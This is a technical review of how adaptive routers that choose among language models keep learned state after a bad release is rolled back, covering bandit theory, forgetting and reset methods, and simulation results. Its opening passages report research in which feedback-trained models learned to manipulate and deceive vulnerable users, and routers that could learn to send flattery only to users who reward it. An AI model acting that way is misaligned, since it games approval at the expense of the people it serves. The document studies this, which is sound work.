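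Selecting among replies or models can change what users see even when nobody retrains the chatbot. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a chat app that kept the chatbot's weights fixed, generated several replies at each turn, and showed the one that a separate model predicted would be most engaging. Lu and colleagues, who worked on the same app, proposed applying this idea to the choice of model, using a router trained for engagement. A classifier would learn from signals such as a user asking for a new reply and pick the model likely to give the most engaging response.

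Training a model on approval can have stronger effects than using approval to select among models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved well with everyone else. On a single call, a router can't invent a manipulative tactic that no model in its pool uses, but it might still learn to target people. A router that keeps separate counts for each user, an option in vLLM Semantic Router, could learn to send flattering answers only to the people who reward them.

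### When routing changes the users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that can raise their scores by changing the people or conditions they face. For example, a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning to predict better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the system would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited training. A system that optimizes only its immediate reward should have no reason to drive readers away, because the benefit comes later.

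They tested this with a simple game. In each round the learner could "defect", which raised its current reward by 0.5 but lowered the next one by 1, or "cooperate", which did neither. The learners were meant to maximize only the current reward, so they should have defected, and ordinary ones did. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this loop, large populations often learned to cooperate, because it selected for a long-term benefit that the learners' own training ignored.

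An operator can create an outer loop like this without meaning to. Suppose a company tries several router settings on separate groups of users and keeps the one that brings the most people back. Each router may learn only from immediate thanks, but the company's choice favours whatever makes users return, which could include flattery.

One result needs no outer loop and bears more directly on routers. Krueger and colleagues also tried a learner that kept a running value for each action and occasionally picked one at random, which makes it a two-armed bandit in this game. In three of five runs, it continued to cooperate 80 to 90% of the time. Because the learner tended to repeat its actions, each action's value came to include the delayed effects of having chosen it earlier. A router could misassign credit in the same way if flattery put users in a good mood for several turns. The flattering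 model would handle most of those turns, and the router would credit it for thanks that its earlier answers had made more likely.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site in which each recommended article changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the site. They built these effects in, so the simulation can't show how strong such effects are in real life. Adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also moved faster and further.

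If a router changes who uses a product or what they ask, the product may receive different prompts even after a rollback. The limit derived from the mixture formula does not account for this, because it compares answers to the same prompt. Restoring the routing state along with the model would not bring back users who had left. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of drift by moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from its own influence. This largely worked in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

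## Why can the learned state outlast a rollback, and for how long?

A rollback stops the bad answers at once, but only new results can correct the router's estimates. Those results depend on where the router sends requests, so if a bad release has lowered a model's estimate, the restored model may get too few requests to raise it again.

### An example with two models

Suppose model A has answered 100 requests and succeeded on 90. A bad release under the same name answers 50 more and succeeds on 25. The record now shows 115 successes in 150 tries, an estimate of 0.767. Model B, the rival, stands at 0.82. The operator rolls A back, and it again succeeds 90% of the time. After n further tries, A's estimate is on average

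(115 + 0.9n) / (150 + n)

which reaches 0.82 when n is 100. The bad release answered 50 requests, and A needs twice that many to draw level with B.

The number is large because a try by the bad version lowers A's standing against B more than a try by the good version raises it. Relative to B's success rate of 0.82, each good-version try gains A 0.08 of a success on average, and each bad-version try loses it 0.32, so it takes four good-version tries to offset one bad one. Offsetting 50 bad-version tries takes 200 good ones, and A had only 100 before the release, so it needs 100 more after the rollback. If B's success rate were 0.88, A would need 850 tries after the rollback, though each request sent to B instead of A would then lose only 0.02 of a success on average, rather than 0.08.

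A long record of good results gives a model's estimate some protection against a bad release. In one set of experiments, Taberner-Miller started the models with earlier data equivalent to 1,164 results. If those results showed a 90% success rate, the bad release could answer about 290 requests before A's estimate fell to 0.82.

A router that always chooses the highest estimate gives A none of the 100 tries it needs. A's estimate stays at 0.767, B keeps getting the requests, and about eight more requests in every hundred fail than would with A. This continues until B's estimate falls below A's, which is unlikely if B has a long record and doesn't get worse.

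Strictly, such a router would have dropped A earlier, after about 25 bad-version answers, and would count the other 25 only if feedback arrived late. Late feedback can also delay A's recovery after the rollback. If the router receives 20 more ratings of the withdrawn release, half of them failures, and records them under A's name, A needs another 80 good-version tries.

### A few requests from exploration

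Routers that explore still send the restored model some requests. Suppose the router uses Thompson sampling and B's 0.82 comes from 1,000 results. A's random draw then beats B's on about 6% of requests at first. Each good answer raises A's chance of being chosen again, and if A's results follow its average exactly, it gets its 100 tries within roughly 600 requests. The other 500 go to B, which fails on about 40 more of them than A would have.

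If we multiply every count by ten, the two estimates stay the same, but their uncertainty is much smaller. A's draw then wins less than once in 500,000 requests. A busy product can therefore take far longer to recover than a quiet one with the same success rates.

Some designs exclude a demoted model before exploration begins. *Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a router for multi-agent systems that first shortlists agents, normally three, using a score that includes each agent's past success. LinUCB then chooses from the shortlist, so an agent that a bad release has pushed off the list gets no benefit from LinUCB's uncertainty bonus.

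The router in Li and Li (2025), *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, chooses a limited set of models to run until the next scheduled update. A model outside the set gets no requests. Its estimate and bonus depend only on results it has already produced, so neither rises before that update. This is reasonable if each model's average quality never changes, as Li and Li assume, but a rollback breaks that assumption.

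### What forgetting changes

A forgetting factor gives the bad release's results less weight over time. In LinUCB, it does this by shrinking the matrix and the vector together, so forgetting alone raises the uncertainty bonus but leaves the predicted reward unchanged.

In the two-model example, a forgetting factor of 0.997, the value in Taberner-Miller's router, shrinks A's record from 115 successes in 150 tries to about 42 in 55 after 333 requests that don't go to A. The ratio stays at 0.767 until the router tries A again, but A then needs only about 37 tries with the good version to catch up, or about five after 1,000 idle requests. Taberner-Miller writes that without forgetting, LinUCB may need hundreds or thousands of new observations to override old ones.

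Whether the router tries A again depends on the size of A's bonus. Taberner-Miller's router raises the bonus of a model that has gone without requests by a factor of up to about 14, but the constant that scales the bonus was only 0.01 in the experiments. If the router described every request with the same single number, A's bonus would start at about 0.0008 and never exceed 0.012, far short of the 0.053 that separates A from B. With 26 numbers per request, the evidence is spread more thinly and the bonus is about five times larger. By a rough calculation that ignores differences in cost, A would then get a typical request after about 1,700 requests without one. Unusual requests, on which the router has less evidence, would reach A sooner. In Taberner-Miller's simulation, a restored model had regained only a little of its lost traffic after 608 requests.

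Success and failure counts can behave differently. If the router multiplies only the observed results by a factor g and keeps its prior, A's counts become

α = 1 + 115g

β = 1 + 35g

As g falls, the estimate drifts toward the prior's mean of 0.5. After 1,000 idle requests it is about 0.71, further from the true value of 0.9 than when the operator rolled A back. Thompson sampling still selects A more often, because the spread of plausible values also widens. Once the old evidence is gone, A's draw exceeds 0.82 on 18% of requests.

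A more favourable prior would raise A's estimate instead. Suppose the prior had a mean of 0.95, the value LiteLLM's sample output shows for a "smart" model on analytical reasoning, and counted for ten results. A's estimate would then pass 0.82 after about 600 requests, without any new answers from A. The operator's opinion, which happens to be closer to the truth here, would have replaced the bad release's record. If the router shrinks the prior along with the results, the estimate does not change, as in LinUCB.

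### Why rare retries make a router slow

Statisticians have studied this problem as the switching bandit, in which each option's average reward stays constant for a while and then jumps. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that methods which do very well when nothing changes must do badly after some changes. They measured performance by regret, the reward lost, summed over requests, by comparison with always making the best choice. Their Theorem 13 gives

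regret with a change ≥ C · T / regret without a change

where T is the number of requests and C depends on the rewards. The theorem applies to methods that try the weakest option a moderate number of times, within limits the paper gives.

The proof divides the T requests into equal periods and picks one at random. During that period only, the weakest option becomes the best. A method with low regret in a stable world rarely tries the weakest option, so it probably tries it only a few times or not at all during the period. Its observations are then much the same as if nothing had changed, and it keeps making the same choices.

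Over T requests, the standard upper-confidence-bound method, UCB-1, tries a weak option only about log T times. Its regret after a badly timed change is therefore at least of the order of T / log T, or about 72,000 over a million requests, ignoring constant factors. Garivier and Moulines show that no method can keep its regret below the order of √T, here 1,000, in both the stable and the changing case.

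A rollback resembles the change in the proof, since a model the router has nearly stopped trying suddenly becomes the best. But the theorem concerns the worst-case timing of that change, so it doesn't establish how long a particular rollback will take to affect a router's choices.

Garivier and Moulines also simulated an option that improves and then returns to its old level. Over 10,000 rounds, the first option succeeded 50% of the time and the second 30%. The third succeeded 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it succeeded 90% of the time. UCB-1 switched to the third option quickly because it had little evidence about that option. After round 5,000, it took a very long time to go back to the first option.

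The delay comes from simple averaging. If an option has 2,000 results at 90%, its average falls to 50% only after another 8,000 results at 40%, and only 5,000 rounds remained. The exploration bonus shortens the delay somewhat.

If a release does unusually well before the operator withdraws it, the router overrates the restored model. The router keeps choosing that model, so each request adds evidence against the high estimate, and enough traffic corrects it. The router can correct an underestimate only through exploration, because it otherwise sends that model no requests.

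### Discounting and sliding windows

Garivier and Moulines analysed two remedies. Discounted UCB multiplies old results by a forgetting factor, which leaves an idle model's average unchanged, as in LinUCB, but raises its bonus until the router tries it again. Sliding-window UCB, which they introduced, uses only the last τ requests. For model i, it adds

average = (total reward from i in the last τ requests) / N

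bonus = B √(ξ log(min(t, τ)) / N)

where N is the number of those requests that went to i, t is the number of requests so far, B is the largest possible reward and ξ is a constant. Once τ requests have passed since the bad release's last result, none of its results affect the estimate. If the window contains no results at all for a model, N is zero and the bonus is infinite, so the router has to try the model. Starvation can't last longer than the window.

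The price is that good evidence expires too, and the router must keep testing models it has already found to be worse. Theorem 7 puts the two costs side by side. The expected number of times the router chooses model i when another is better is at most

c · T log τ / τ + τ · Υ + log² τ

where Υ is the number of changes and c grows as the gap between the models shrinks. The first term is the cost of repeated testing, which falls as the window gets longer. The second allows up to τ wrong choices after each change. Theorem 1 gives a similar bound for discounting with a forgetting factor γ:

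c₁ · T(1 − γ) log(1/(1 − γ)) + c₂ · Υ/(1 − γ) · log(1/(1 − γ))

Here 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the window length.

If the operator knows the number of requests T and the number of changes Υ in advance, the best window is about 2B√(T log T / Υ). For rewards between 0 and 1 and a million requests, the window is about 5,300 requests with two changes (the bad release and its rollback) and about 1,700 with twenty. Taberner-Miller's factor of 0.997 gives a memory of about 333 requests, which suits a much less stable service. With windows or factors tuned this way, the regret of both methods grows as √(ΥT) up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible rate.

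The theorem is more useful for choosing τ than for predicting losses. With a gap of 0.08, as between A and B, the bound allows more than 500,000 of the million requests to go to the weaker model. In the simulation, both remedies did much better than this bound, and both responded to the changes well before UCB-1 did.

A sliding window also needs more storage because the router has to keep its last τ choices and results, while the products described earlier keep only totals.

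Routers for language models have begun to use windows. *BALLAD* (Verma, Anand and Ranu, 2026) chooses among models that take turns improving a program for a hard optimization problem. A model earns credit when later programs build successfully on its work. *BALLAD* limits this credit to a recent window because an estimate that pools all past results lags behind the current state. But each model's score also includes the highest result that model has ever produced, which can never fall. If a withdrawn release had produced that result, the restored model would keep the benefit.

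### Detecting the change

A router can look for a sudden change and clear the record when it finds one, instead of forgetting at a steady rate. Xia, Guo and colleagues (2024) do this in *Which LLM to Play?* with TI-UCB, a method designed for models that improve through fine-tuning as the router uses them and then level off.

TI-UCB splits a model's last 2ω results into an older and a newer window of ω each. It fits a line to each window and predicts the next reward from each line. If the two predictions differ by more than γ/2, the router restarts that model's record. Here γ is a threshold, not a forgetting factor. In most of the experiments ω was 100 and γ was 0.3, so the predictions had to differ by more than 0.15 for a restart.

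The test uses only the model's own results and needs 2ω of them, or 200 with these settings, so a restored model that gets no requests can never trigger it. TI-UCB avoids this problem with a very large exploration bonus. For a model with 150 results and a horizon of 30,000 requests, the published formula gives a bonus of about 5.9, while rewards range from 0 to 1, so A would get requests almost as often as B. A router that used the test with a small bonus would not have this protection.

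The test can also raise false alarms, clearing the record when nothing has changed. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time and the router sees only success or failure. A line fitted to 100 such results and extended 100 results ahead has a typical error of about 0.16. This is larger than the threshold, so the test would often raise a false alarm. Xia and colleagues found that very short windows caused false detections and very long ones caused late detections. On their language model task, TI-UCB beat the other methods they tested for windows between 2 and 128.

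They also prove that regret grows only with the logarithm of T, plus ω for each model. But the logarithm is multiplied by 4,096 and divided by the square of the smallest gap between models. For a gap of 0.08 and a million requests, the bound exceeds seven million, even though no router's regret can exceed one million.

### Resetting at a known time

Detection is unnecessary if the router can be told when a model changed, and an operator who performs a rollback knows the time exactly. Guan and colleagues give a bound for this case. Their Theorem A.15 covers Reset-LinUCB, which clears its matrix and vector at each of M known changes. With high probability,

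regret ≤ 2β √(2d log(1 + T/λ)) · √((M + 1)T)

where d is the number of values that describe each choice, β sets the width of the confidence range, and λ is the starting value on the matrix's diagonal. The M changes divide the requests into M + 1 stretches, and the router learns afresh in each. A bad release and its rollback make M equal to 2, so the bound is √3, or about 1.7, times the bound for a world that never changes.

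The theorem assumes that rewards depend linearly on the description, that the best agent is always on the shortlist, and that feedback is immediate. In Symphony-Coord, however, feedback can arrive after several agents have voted on an answer. If the router resets at rollback and then accepts late ratings of the withdrawn release, the new record starts with bad data.

A reset may also miss part of the state. Guan and colleagues use one matrix and one vector for all agents and distinguish the agents by features such as current load and past reputation. Clearing the matrix and vector therefore discards evidence about every agent, yet the reputation score of the agent that had the bad release stays as it was. (What a reset costs in practice is a question for later.)

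### The bad release as corrupted data

If the router isn't notified of a rollback, we can treat the bad release's results as false reports about the restored version. Some bandit research studies rewards that an adversary has altered, for example through click fraud or fake reviews. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced the standard model, in which the corruption at each request is the largest change to any option's reward, and C is the total over all requests.

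The count includes requests that went to other models. If A's bad release was live for 500 requests and lowered its success rate from 90% to 50%, C is about 0.4 × 500 = 200, even if A answered only 50 of them.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, proved that with high probability the regret of their method is at most of the order of

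K·C + Σ (log T / Δᵢ) · log((K/δ) log T)

where K is the number of options, Δᵢ is the gap between option i and the best one, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and the sum runs over every option except the best. Corruption adds a fixed amount to the regret, and this amount doesn't grow with the number of requests after the rollback. By contrast, a small amount of corruption can make an ordinary method such as UCB drop the best option, after which its losses may grow in proportion to T.

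The method, called BARBAR, works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the one before. It uses the latest epoch to estimate how far each option falls short of the best, then gives each option a number of tries in the next epoch inversely proportional to the square of that shortfall. An option with twice the estimated shortfall gets a quarter as many tries, but every option gets some.

Estimating from only the previous epoch's results limits the damage. If bad results make up a small share of an epoch, they distort the next epoch's estimates by about that share. The next epoch is about four times as long, so the total loss is a fixed multiple of the number of bad results, however long the first epoch was.

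BARBAR would need many requests to run as published. With two models, a million requests and a 1% chance of failure, the first epoch alone takes about 21,000 requests, split evenly between the models. The accounting also overstates the router's losses when applied to a rollback. It is based on A being good throughout, so it counts a loss whenever the router avoids A, even while A was faulty.

For routers like LinUCB, *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) gives a bound of the order of

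d√T + d^(3/2) · C

ignoring logarithms, for a router that doesn't know C. With the 26 numbers in Taberner-Miller's descriptions, d^(3/2) is about 133, so in the bound each unit of corruption counts 133 times. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, limit the damage by weighting the results. A result counts for less when the router has little evidence about that kind of request, which is where one false result would move the estimate most. Their regret nearly matches the lowest possible, with or without corruption.

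All of these methods assume that nobody knows which results are false, but an operator who has recorded the version that produced each result can identify exactly which ones to remove.

### When the models are equally good

If A is better than B, a router that explores enough eventually returns to A. If the two are equally good, nothing may push the router back to its earlier split. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, studied how Thompson sampling divides its choices between two identical options. When both always succeed, the first option's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, but when both always fail, each ends up with half.

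The reason is a feedback loop. If the options have n₁ and n₂ successes and no failures, the chance of choosing the first is

(n₁ + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ + 2)

An option that is ahead is more likely to get the next request, and a success puts it further ahead. Failures shrink its lead, because the option with more tries then has the worse record.

Suppose that a temporary detour has left A with 10 successes and B with 90 when the operator completes a rollback, and that both succeed on every request from then on. By the formula, A's chance of getting the next request is 11/102, or about 11%. Its expected share of all later requests is the same, however long the router runs. In any single run the share drifts up or down before settling, but it has no tendency to return to half.

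Kalvit and Zeevi's proof covers only success rates of 0 and 100%. For rates in between, they ran 20,000 simulations of 10,000 choices each and found that the split quickly becomes less predictable as the success rate rises from zero. They prove that UCB, in contrast, tends toward an even split, but extremely slowly. The error shrinks at a rate of √(log log n / log n), which is still 0.44 after a million choices.

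An uneven traffic split doesn't lower the reward, since both models earn the same. It can still matter if the models differ in ways the feedback doesn't measure. For example, users may thank two models equally often even though one gives unsafe advice more often. A shift in traffic during a bad release could then permanently change the overall rate of unsafe advice.

Chance also makes carry-over harder to measure. Two copies of a product could start with the same counts, never have a bad release, and still end up with very different splits. If A's share was 60% before a bad release and 30% after the rollback, an operator can't attribute the whole difference to the release without knowing how much the share would have changed by chance.

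### Frozen routers

A frozen router cannot correct itself through exploration. If it was trained on a bad release's answers, those answers will keep affecting its choices until its developers retrain it, no matter how many good answers follow the rollback. When Guan and colleagues ran their LinUCB selector on a long series of tasks with updates switched off, its performance declined, while the version that kept learning improved.

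The timing of the training data can matter more than its quantity. Moslem and Kelleher describe PORT, which sets its routing weights once, using the first part of a request stream, and applies them to the rest. If a model were faulty during that first part, its low score would affect every later request, even if the operator restored the model an hour afterward.

Some designs make the record easier to replace. ICL-Router, also covered in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, represents each model by a profile of its results on a few sample requests. This design is meant to let an operator add a new model without retraining the router. The same procedure could give a restored model a fresh profile or bring back the one it had before the release. EmbedLLM, which learns a compact description of each model, needs retraining when a new model is added to the pool.

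Retraining helps only if the new data exclude the withdrawn release. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method that trains routers on ordinary logs, in which each request has an answer from only one model. The method corrects for differences in the kinds of request each model received, but it does not separate two versions that share a name. If the logs still list the bad release's failures under the name A, the retrained router will learn them again.

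## What happened when a model was degraded and then restored in experiments?

In a simulation, Taberner-Miller made one of three models worse for a while and then restored it. Quality came back almost to its earlier level, but the restored model regained only a small part of its lost traffic. This is the closest available evidence, as no published study seems to have rolled back a language model under a live adaptive router and measured what effects remained.

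### Three models and three phases

Taberner-Miller took prompts from nine public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. All three models answered every prompt in advance, and an AI judge, DeepSeek-R1, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for reasoning, instruction following and clarity. During the simulation, the router received only the score for the chosen model's answer.

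| Model | Average score | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.793 | $0.00003 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.923 | $0.00053 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.932 | $0.015 |

Gemini scores barely higher than Mistral but costs about 28 times as much. The main results use a moderate budget averaging $0.00066 per request. This limits Gemini to no more than about 4% of requests, so for most prompts the router is effectively choosing between Mistral and Llama.

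Each run had three phases of 608 requests, or 1,824 in all. The first was normal. In the second, Mistral's score fell to 0.75, about 18% below normal. It kept answering at its usual price, so the fault could be detected only from the lower scores. In the third, Mistral's normal scores returned. Taberner-Miller ran this with 20 random seeds and used the same prompts in the first and third phases.

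### Why quality recovered more than traffic

Mistral's share of traffic fell from 71% in the first phase to 50% in the second, then rose to 54% in the third. The average score in the third phase was 0.863, which is 97.5% of the first phase's 0.885 (95% confidence interval 96.7% to 98.2%).

Most of the quality came back because Mistral improved, not because the router changed its choices. About half the requests were still going to Mistral when its normal scores returned, so those answers got better at once. The average scores give a rough idea of how much this contributed. Suppose Mistral's share had stayed at 50% and the missing 21 points had all gone to Llama, which scores 0.130 lower. The average would then have been

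0.885 − 0.21 × 0.130 = 0.858

or 96.9% of the original level. By this estimate, relearning after the restoration added only about half a percentage point. The same method predicts 0.885 − 0.17 × 0.130 = 0.863 for the actual share of 54%. This matches the measured score, so most of the displaced requests probably did go to Llama.

The 97.5% figure also overstates the recovery because the three models' scores are close together. At this budget, a router that never used Mistral again could send 4% of requests to Gemini and the rest to Llama and still score about 90% of the original level. Measured from that 90% baseline, 97.5% is about three quarters of the way to full recovery.

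If the shares are averages over each phase, as the scores are, Mistral's share may have been higher than 54% at the end of the third phase. Still, on average, at least 17% of prompts must have changed models, and perhaps more, because changes that cancel out don't show up in the shares.

If the models differed more on some other measure, such as how often they refuse requests, the same displaced traffic would have a larger effect.

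Taberner-Miller also tested a router with no budget limit. Its average score hardly changed when Mistral got worse (0.925 before, 0.926 during) because it could replace Mistral with Gemini. Gemini's share of requests rose by about 17 points and costs rose by 24%, so cost was a much better sign of the change than the quality score. Quality was back to normal in the third phase, but this is weak evidence that the traffic was too. The two models' scores differ by only 0.009, so moving 17% of requests between them changes the average by 0.0015.

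### Larger drops and longer recoveries

In a follow-up study at the moderate budget, Taberner-Miller lowered Mistral's average score to levels between 0.05 and 0.85. The router counted as fully recovered if its score in the third phase was at least 97% of its score in the first. Taberner-Miller measured each drop relative to the router's first-phase average of about 0.89, so lowering Mistral's score to 0.75, as in the main test, counts as a drop of about 16%.

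| Requests after the restoration | Largest drop with full recovery | Score after the most severe drops |
|---|---|---|
| 608 | about 17% | about 90% of the original |
| 1,216 | about 30% | about 93% of the original |

The threshold for "full recovery" is lenient. The main test passes it even though Mistral was still missing 17 of the 21 points of traffic it had lost. The 90% figure is weak evidence of recovery, because a router that had stopped using Mistral would score about the same. So after the most severe drops, the router made almost no use of the restored model over the next 608 requests as a whole. Over 1,216 requests, it closed a little more than a quarter of the gap.

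Once Mistral's drop exceeded about 50%, a larger drop barely changed the score after restoration, probably because the router had already almost stopped using Mistral.

Taberner-Miller credits the recovery mainly to the forgetting factor of 0.997. The uncertainty bonus for a neglected model can also help, but the cost penalty can outweigh it when the budget is limited. Scores were still rising at the end of the longer runs, with no sign of levelling off, so the remaining loss looks temporary. The runs with the most severe drops ended too early to confirm this.

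The longer third phase used all 1,216 test prompts that had not appeared in the second. Taberner-Miller describes them as fresh, but the test set has only 1,824 prompts, so if the first phase also drew on this set, half of the 1,216 had already appeared there.

After drops of 10% or less, the router sometimes scored higher in the third phase than in the first. Taberner-Miller attributes this to the router trying other models while Mistral was worse and learning that some of them suited certain prompts better. For example, Llama might answer simple trivia as well as Mistral at about a twentieth of the cost. A router that had always sent trivia to Mistral would not have learned this until Mistral's scores fell. After Mistral was restored, the router could keep sending trivia to Llama and spend the savings on Gemini for hard problems. What the router learns this way improves the product, and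 an operator who cleared its record would lose that improvement.

Ordinary learning could also explain these findings. The router had received 1,216 results by the start of the third phase, and it might have improved by then even if Mistral had never changed. A comparison with an undisturbed run of the same length would distinguish between the two explanations, but the ratios compare the third phase only with the first.

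### A price cut and its reversal

In another test, the models' quality stayed the same and Gemini's price changed. The price fell to $0.10 per million tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) in the second phase, about the same as Llama's price, and returned to its original level in the third. Taberner-Miller compared four routers. The figures below show their average spending at the moderate budget, where 1.00 means spending exactly at the ceiling.

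| Router | Normal price | Price cut | Price restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting, no budget control | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| The same, but told of price changes | 0.57 | 0.44 | 2.14 |
| Forgetting, no budget control | 1.50 | 0.43 | 4.13 |
| Forgetting and budget control | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Only the router with budget control returned to its spending ceiling. It used Gemini much more while the price was low, then cut back when the price rose. On a tighter budget, the cheap phase raised its average score by 0.071. Across all three budgets, it never overspent by more than about 4% in any phase.

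Spending recovered more readily than Mistral's traffic had because the router gets cost information from every request, whichever model answers it. When Gemini became expensive again, the budget multiplier began to rise within a few requests, whereas the router could detect Mistral's improvement only from requests it sent to Mistral. Many mixtures of models cost the same, so spending can return to the ceiling even if some prompts don't go back to their old models.

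The router that was aware of the price changes spent almost four times as much in the third phase as in the first, with the same prompts and prices. On the loosest budget, its spending instead fell from 3.07 times the ceiling to 0.94 times. Something from the middle of the experiment evidently persisted. It could have been what the router had learned about Gemini or how the experiment adjusted the router to each new price, but the results don't show which.

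The forgetting router without budget control also spent far more at the end, but the price cut may not be the reason. If the router had no information about the new price, the cut couldn't have affected its choices. Forgetting alone could have raised spending because, as Taberner-Miller notes, the growing uncertainty bonus makes the router more likely to choose expensive models when its estimates for them are uncertain.

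### What the simulation leaves out

All these results come from a fixed table of scores. The router received a score for every request without delay, but most users of a real product never rate an answer. If one request in ten produced a rating, a router with a memory of about 333 requests would rely on about 33 ratings. Taberner-Miller lists delayed, noisy and sparse feedback among the conditions still to test.

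The faults were artificial too. In the follow-up study, Taberner-Miller lowered Mistral's scores by a similar amount on all prompts. A real release might get worse at billing questions and better at code, and the router would then have to learn which kinds of prompts had got worse and by how much.

Taberner-Miller chose the router's forgetting factor and amount of exploration partly by simulating an even larger failure of Mistral on a separate set of prompts. Judged only on performance in steady conditions, the best setting was no forgetting. The simulated failure never ended, so it tested how well the router copes with a fault but not how quickly it returns to a model afterwards. The router might recover faster with other settings.

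Reusing the first phase's prompts made the comparison fairer, but it meant the router had already processed every third-phase request. This probably helped the router only a little, because forgetting had by then reduced the weight of anything it learned in the first phase to 16% or less.

The measured loss in quality also depends on the use of DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. Taberner-Miller had two other AI models score the answers to 2,000 prompts. Both ranked the three models in the same order as DeepSeek-R1 overall, but each agreed with it about the best model on only about half of the individual prompts. DeepSeek-R1's scores also differed more between models. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Llama trails Mistral by 0.095 instead of about 0.13, so the same displaced traffic would appear to reduce quality less.

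None of the judges measured refusals, tone or safety separately, so a system could score 0.88 both before and after a rollback while refusing different requests or giving riskier advice. The experiment also did not directly measure carry-over. That would require running the third phase twice, once with the router's existing record and once with a copy saved before the fault.

### Tests that never restored the model

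Guan and colleagues degraded one of the stronger agents in a pool of five. They simulated each agent's results on real prompts, using its measured failure rate and response time. A call succeeded if it finished without an error and in the required format. With a LinUCB router that kept learning, the success rate fell from 89% to 84%, and recovery took 69 steps. With a frozen copy of the same router, the rate fell from 90% to 17% and did not recover.

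The agent stayed degraded until the end of the test. If the researchers had restored it, the ranking might well have reversed temporarily. The frozen router would probably have returned to about 90% immediately, while the learning router would have had to relearn to use the agent.

*Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar test with web search, in which one provider fails halfway through. Routing that kept learning helped a lot when the agent had no fallback of its own, but this test also doesn't cover recovery, because the provider stays down.

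A test in *RLCascadeRouter* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a frozen router no longer matches its models. The router can call up to three models per request, deciding after each answer whether to stop. It reads a short text description of each model, so it can use models that were not in its training. After training the router, the researchers replaced the three models it used most, including GPT-5, with three others.

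Without retraining, the router averaged 53.97 across the benchmarks, about 89% of the 60.61 scored by a router trained on the new pool. Weighting the nine benchmarks equally gives 86%.

Both routers used the replacement models on about 98% of requests, but their results differed widely. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the old router scored 66% and the retrained one scored 87%. The retrained router also spent 2.4 times as much, so it must have chosen different replacements, called more of them per request, or both.

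An operator could create a similar mismatch by training a router for a new release and then withdrawing the release. The loss would probably be smaller, because an earlier version of a model is usually closer to its successor than GPT-5 is to the models that replaced it in this experiment. Huang and colleagues did not restore the original models.

*Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) proposes more systematic tests, in which researchers would update one model or change one price, keep the evaluation the same, and report how long the router takes to adapt. They could then test rollback by reversing the model update.

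### Recovery in other kinds of routing

The same problem arises when a system chooses between a model and a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) presents a system that either classifies a case itself or hands it to a human expert whose accuracy varies, such as a radiologist who tires during the morning and recovers after lunch. The system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only when it hands over a case, and it keeps the last result until the next handover. If the radiologist got the last case before lunch wrong, the record still shows a mistake after the radiologist has recovered. In tests with simulated experts, the system was nonetheless consistently more accurate than one that ignored changes over time.

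Traffic did return in one report from a working service. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes how eBay chooses among companies that deliver text messages with login codes. In one incident, the main provider slowed down and began dropping requests. Its share of traffic was 68.5% before the fault, 45% when the router detected it and 15% five minutes later. The share rose to 25% fifteen minutes after detection and to 68.0% after thirty.

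eBay's router differs from Taberner-Miller's in ways that make a full return easier. It kept sending 3% of traffic to the faulty provider as a probe, so it had fresh evidence as soon as the provider recovered. In the sample configuration that Sundar and Morabia give, the main measures cover only the last five minutes, so the fault soon drops out of them. Engineers also set the weights in the scoring formula by hand, which leaves no learned weights to correct. Part of the delay was deliberate, since the router waits for a while after a recovery and limits how fast traffic can move, in case the provider fails again.

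Sundar and Morabia call the incident representative, and their account is based on anonymized extracts, not raw logs, so it shows that such a recovery is possible but not how often it happens. Text messages give unusually clear feedback because a user either completes the login or doesn't, usually within minutes. Each measurement during the incident also used more than 700 messages. A router for language models could send probes the same way, but it would often have to wait longer to learn whether the answers were good.

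## Do cascades, caches and agent memory also keep a withdrawn model's behaviour?

An adaptive router's statistics affect which model answers a request, but they don't contain the answers. Other parts of a compound AI system do store model output. A cache may hold a model's replies word for word, and an agent's memory may hold notes the model wrote. After a rollback, these parts can keep supplying the withdrawn version's output even if the router chooses correctly.

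The mixture formula doesn't describe such a system, because the system can give an answer that no model in its pool would give. Suppose a faulty release of a support assistant generated a reply stating that refunds take 90 days. After the rollback, no model in the pool would generate that reply, but customers can still see it if the product reuses the stored copy.

### Cascade thresholds

A cascade's threshold only selects among models, but the right threshold depends on how accurate the version in use is at a given confidence score. In the invented example below, two versions of the cheap model give identical answers but report different confidence.

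| Requests | Share answered correctly | Version 1's score | Version 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 70% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 |

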